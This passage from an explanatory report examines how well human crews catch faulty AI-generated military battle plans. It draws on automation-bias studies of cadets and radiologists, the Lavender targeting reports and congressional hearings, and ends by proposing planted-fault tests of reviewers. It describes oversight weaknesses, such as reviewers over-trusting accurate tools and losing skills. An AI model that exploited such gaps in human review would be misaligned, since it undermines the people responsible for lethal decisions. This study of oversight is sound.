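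On the easier tasks, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials where the advice was right, which were about half of the total. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background, Kahn and colleagues estimated 8.3% for the cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

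The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the source of the advice was. In the survey, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the source had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. It made little difference whether the source was a person or a machine. This is encouraging for the Air Force, provided it tells crews honestly how well each tool has been tested.

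The task was much easier than reviewing a battle plan, though. The cadets only had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and they had a guide to the shapes. A battle plan has many parts, and the mistake may be an omission. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a battle manager on the loop sees the software's plan first.

A difference in skill also weakens the comparison with the public. The cadets got 77% of the practice tasks right and the public got 52%, hardly better than chance, so many people in the public sample had little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five tasks measure skill only roughly.

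The study did not cover errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. DASH 2 could have produced such errors, since the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message. A crew that has come to rely on the software might never notice the request in that message.

The figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. Kahn and colleagues reported that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concluded that people were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But they counted any failure to switch answers as a rejection, and they seem to have included trials where the participant's first answer was right.

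The number of trials suggests that the researchers included those where the AI's advice matched the cadet's answer. With 236 cadets, five easier tasks each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The researchers counted 516. If they had kept only the trials where the advice contradicted the cadet, they would have had about half as many. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer was not averse to algorithms, so the true rate of aversion was probably much lower than 44%.

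Doctors have done far worse than the cadets in a similar test. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

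The table applies the cadets' error rate (8.3%) and the very experienced radiologists' (54.5%) to a list of 300 plans. Neither group was reviewing battle plans, so the table only shows how much the results depend on the reviewer.

| Tool's validity rate | Invalid plans in 300 | Approved at the cadets' rate | Approved at the radiologists' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9 | about 1 | about 5 |
| 70% | 90 | about 7 | about 49 |

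A reviewer may also catch a smaller share of the mistakes when the tool is better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a crew reviews 300 plans from each tool. It catches 90% of the invalid plans from the 70% tool, because it expects them, but only a third of those from the 97% tool. It would approve nine bad plans from the worse tool and six from the better one, a much smaller difference than the validity rates suggest.

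### When people overrule a good tool

Rejecting valid plans can also do harm, especially when the software is accurate. Suppose the software produces one plan for each of 100 problems, and the reviewer catches two thirds of the invalid plans but also rejects about a tenth of the valid ones. If 97 of the plans are valid, the reviewer rejects 12, including ten valid ones. If the crew replaces those 12 with its own plans, and 48% of the replacements are valid, it ends up with about 93 valid plans instead of 97.

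The same reviewer would improve a tool whose plans are valid 70% of the time, raising the number of valid plans from 70 to about 76 in 100. With the 97% tool, the crew would do better to replace each rejected plan with the software's next suggestion, which would bring the total to about 99 as long as the second suggestion didn't have the same fault. The benefit of review therefore depends heavily on what the crew does after it rejects a plan. Fixing a single fault, as Nguyen did with her starting points, may be better still.

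Human review could plausibly make the machine's plans worse. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research in which human-machine teams did worse than the most capable people or AI working alone.

Lushenko's own experiment, conducted in October 2023, measured how much officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges said they trusted different uses of AI in strategic decisions. They reported more trust when the AI had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. The experiment did not test whether the officers could tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

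Reviewers may rely on software most where they are least able to check it. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises in which a small number of students at the US Marine Corps' staff college could use a large language model. The students used it most in the early stages and outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when the exercise gave him a job in logistics or information planning. Students working in their own fields often found its answers redundant. The paper draws on surveys and usage rates, and does not report how many errors the students caught.

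Many DASH 3 participants were in the artillery officer's position. The airman who had never worked with electronic warfare would have had trouble writing a jamming plan, and probably spotting a bad one too. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, so a crew whose own plans are valid 48% of the time may catch well over half of the software's mistakes. But if the crew's plans failed because it didn't understand jamming, it would tend to miss the software's jamming mistakes as well.

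A specialist on call would help with that. So would requiring the battle manager to sketch a rough answer before opening the software's list, as the cadets had to. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which the most effective remedies for automation bias made people check the output independently. But sketching an answer takes time, and saving time is one of the software's main attractions.

### Whether review can keep pace

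According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the notice for what was very likely the same hearing, covers decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons.

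An article in Just Security adds that people may lose the skills they need for independent judgement. Battle managers who stop writing plans would get less practice at recognising bad ones. The article also cites reports that Israeli operators often treated recommendations from Lavender, an AI targeting system, as if they were human decisions. But Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted.

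Much of this criticism concerns choosing targets or firing weapons, where a mistake can kill civilians within minutes. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on autonomous weapons by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias is strongest in the same conditions that make autonomy useful. The argument applies less strongly to planning tools, because people still have to carry out the plan and may notice a fault as they do.

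The Air Force replies that the tools free up time for judgement. Capt. Dennis Williams, the Canadian participant in DASH 3, told Henley that using more AI would leave more time for "the human aspects of warfare". Maj. Gen. Claude told Breaking Defense after DASH 2 that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure all the plans were viable.

Other parts of the US military make a similar case. In testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, described building tools that "amplify human judgment". Under Army doctrine, the commander frames the problem and accepts the risk, while the staff does supporting work such as comparing options. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute uses this division to argue that AI belongs with the staff's work.

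A crew saves about 18 minutes on each plan, which is enough time to check the top one properly and compare it with two or three others.

But a crew under pressure may use those minutes for the next request, as Capt. Sochia's team did in May 2026. The critics' worry is therefore most serious when requests are piling up, which is also when crews need the software most. The Air Force's reply is much more convincing for a case like the drifting ship, where the plan has to work for 12 hours.

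Commanders could set a minimum review for risky plans, so that some of the time AI saves goes to checking them. A House draft of the defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that materially influences decisions on the use of force, including systems for operational planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

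Good guidelines would need evidence about how well reviewers catch faulty plans, which would be fairly easy to collect. At the next sprint, the organisers could plant plans with known faults among the software's suggestions and count how many the crews approve when they have one minute, five minutes or as long as they like. Software already tests airport security staff in a similar way by inserting pictures of weapons into their X-ray images.
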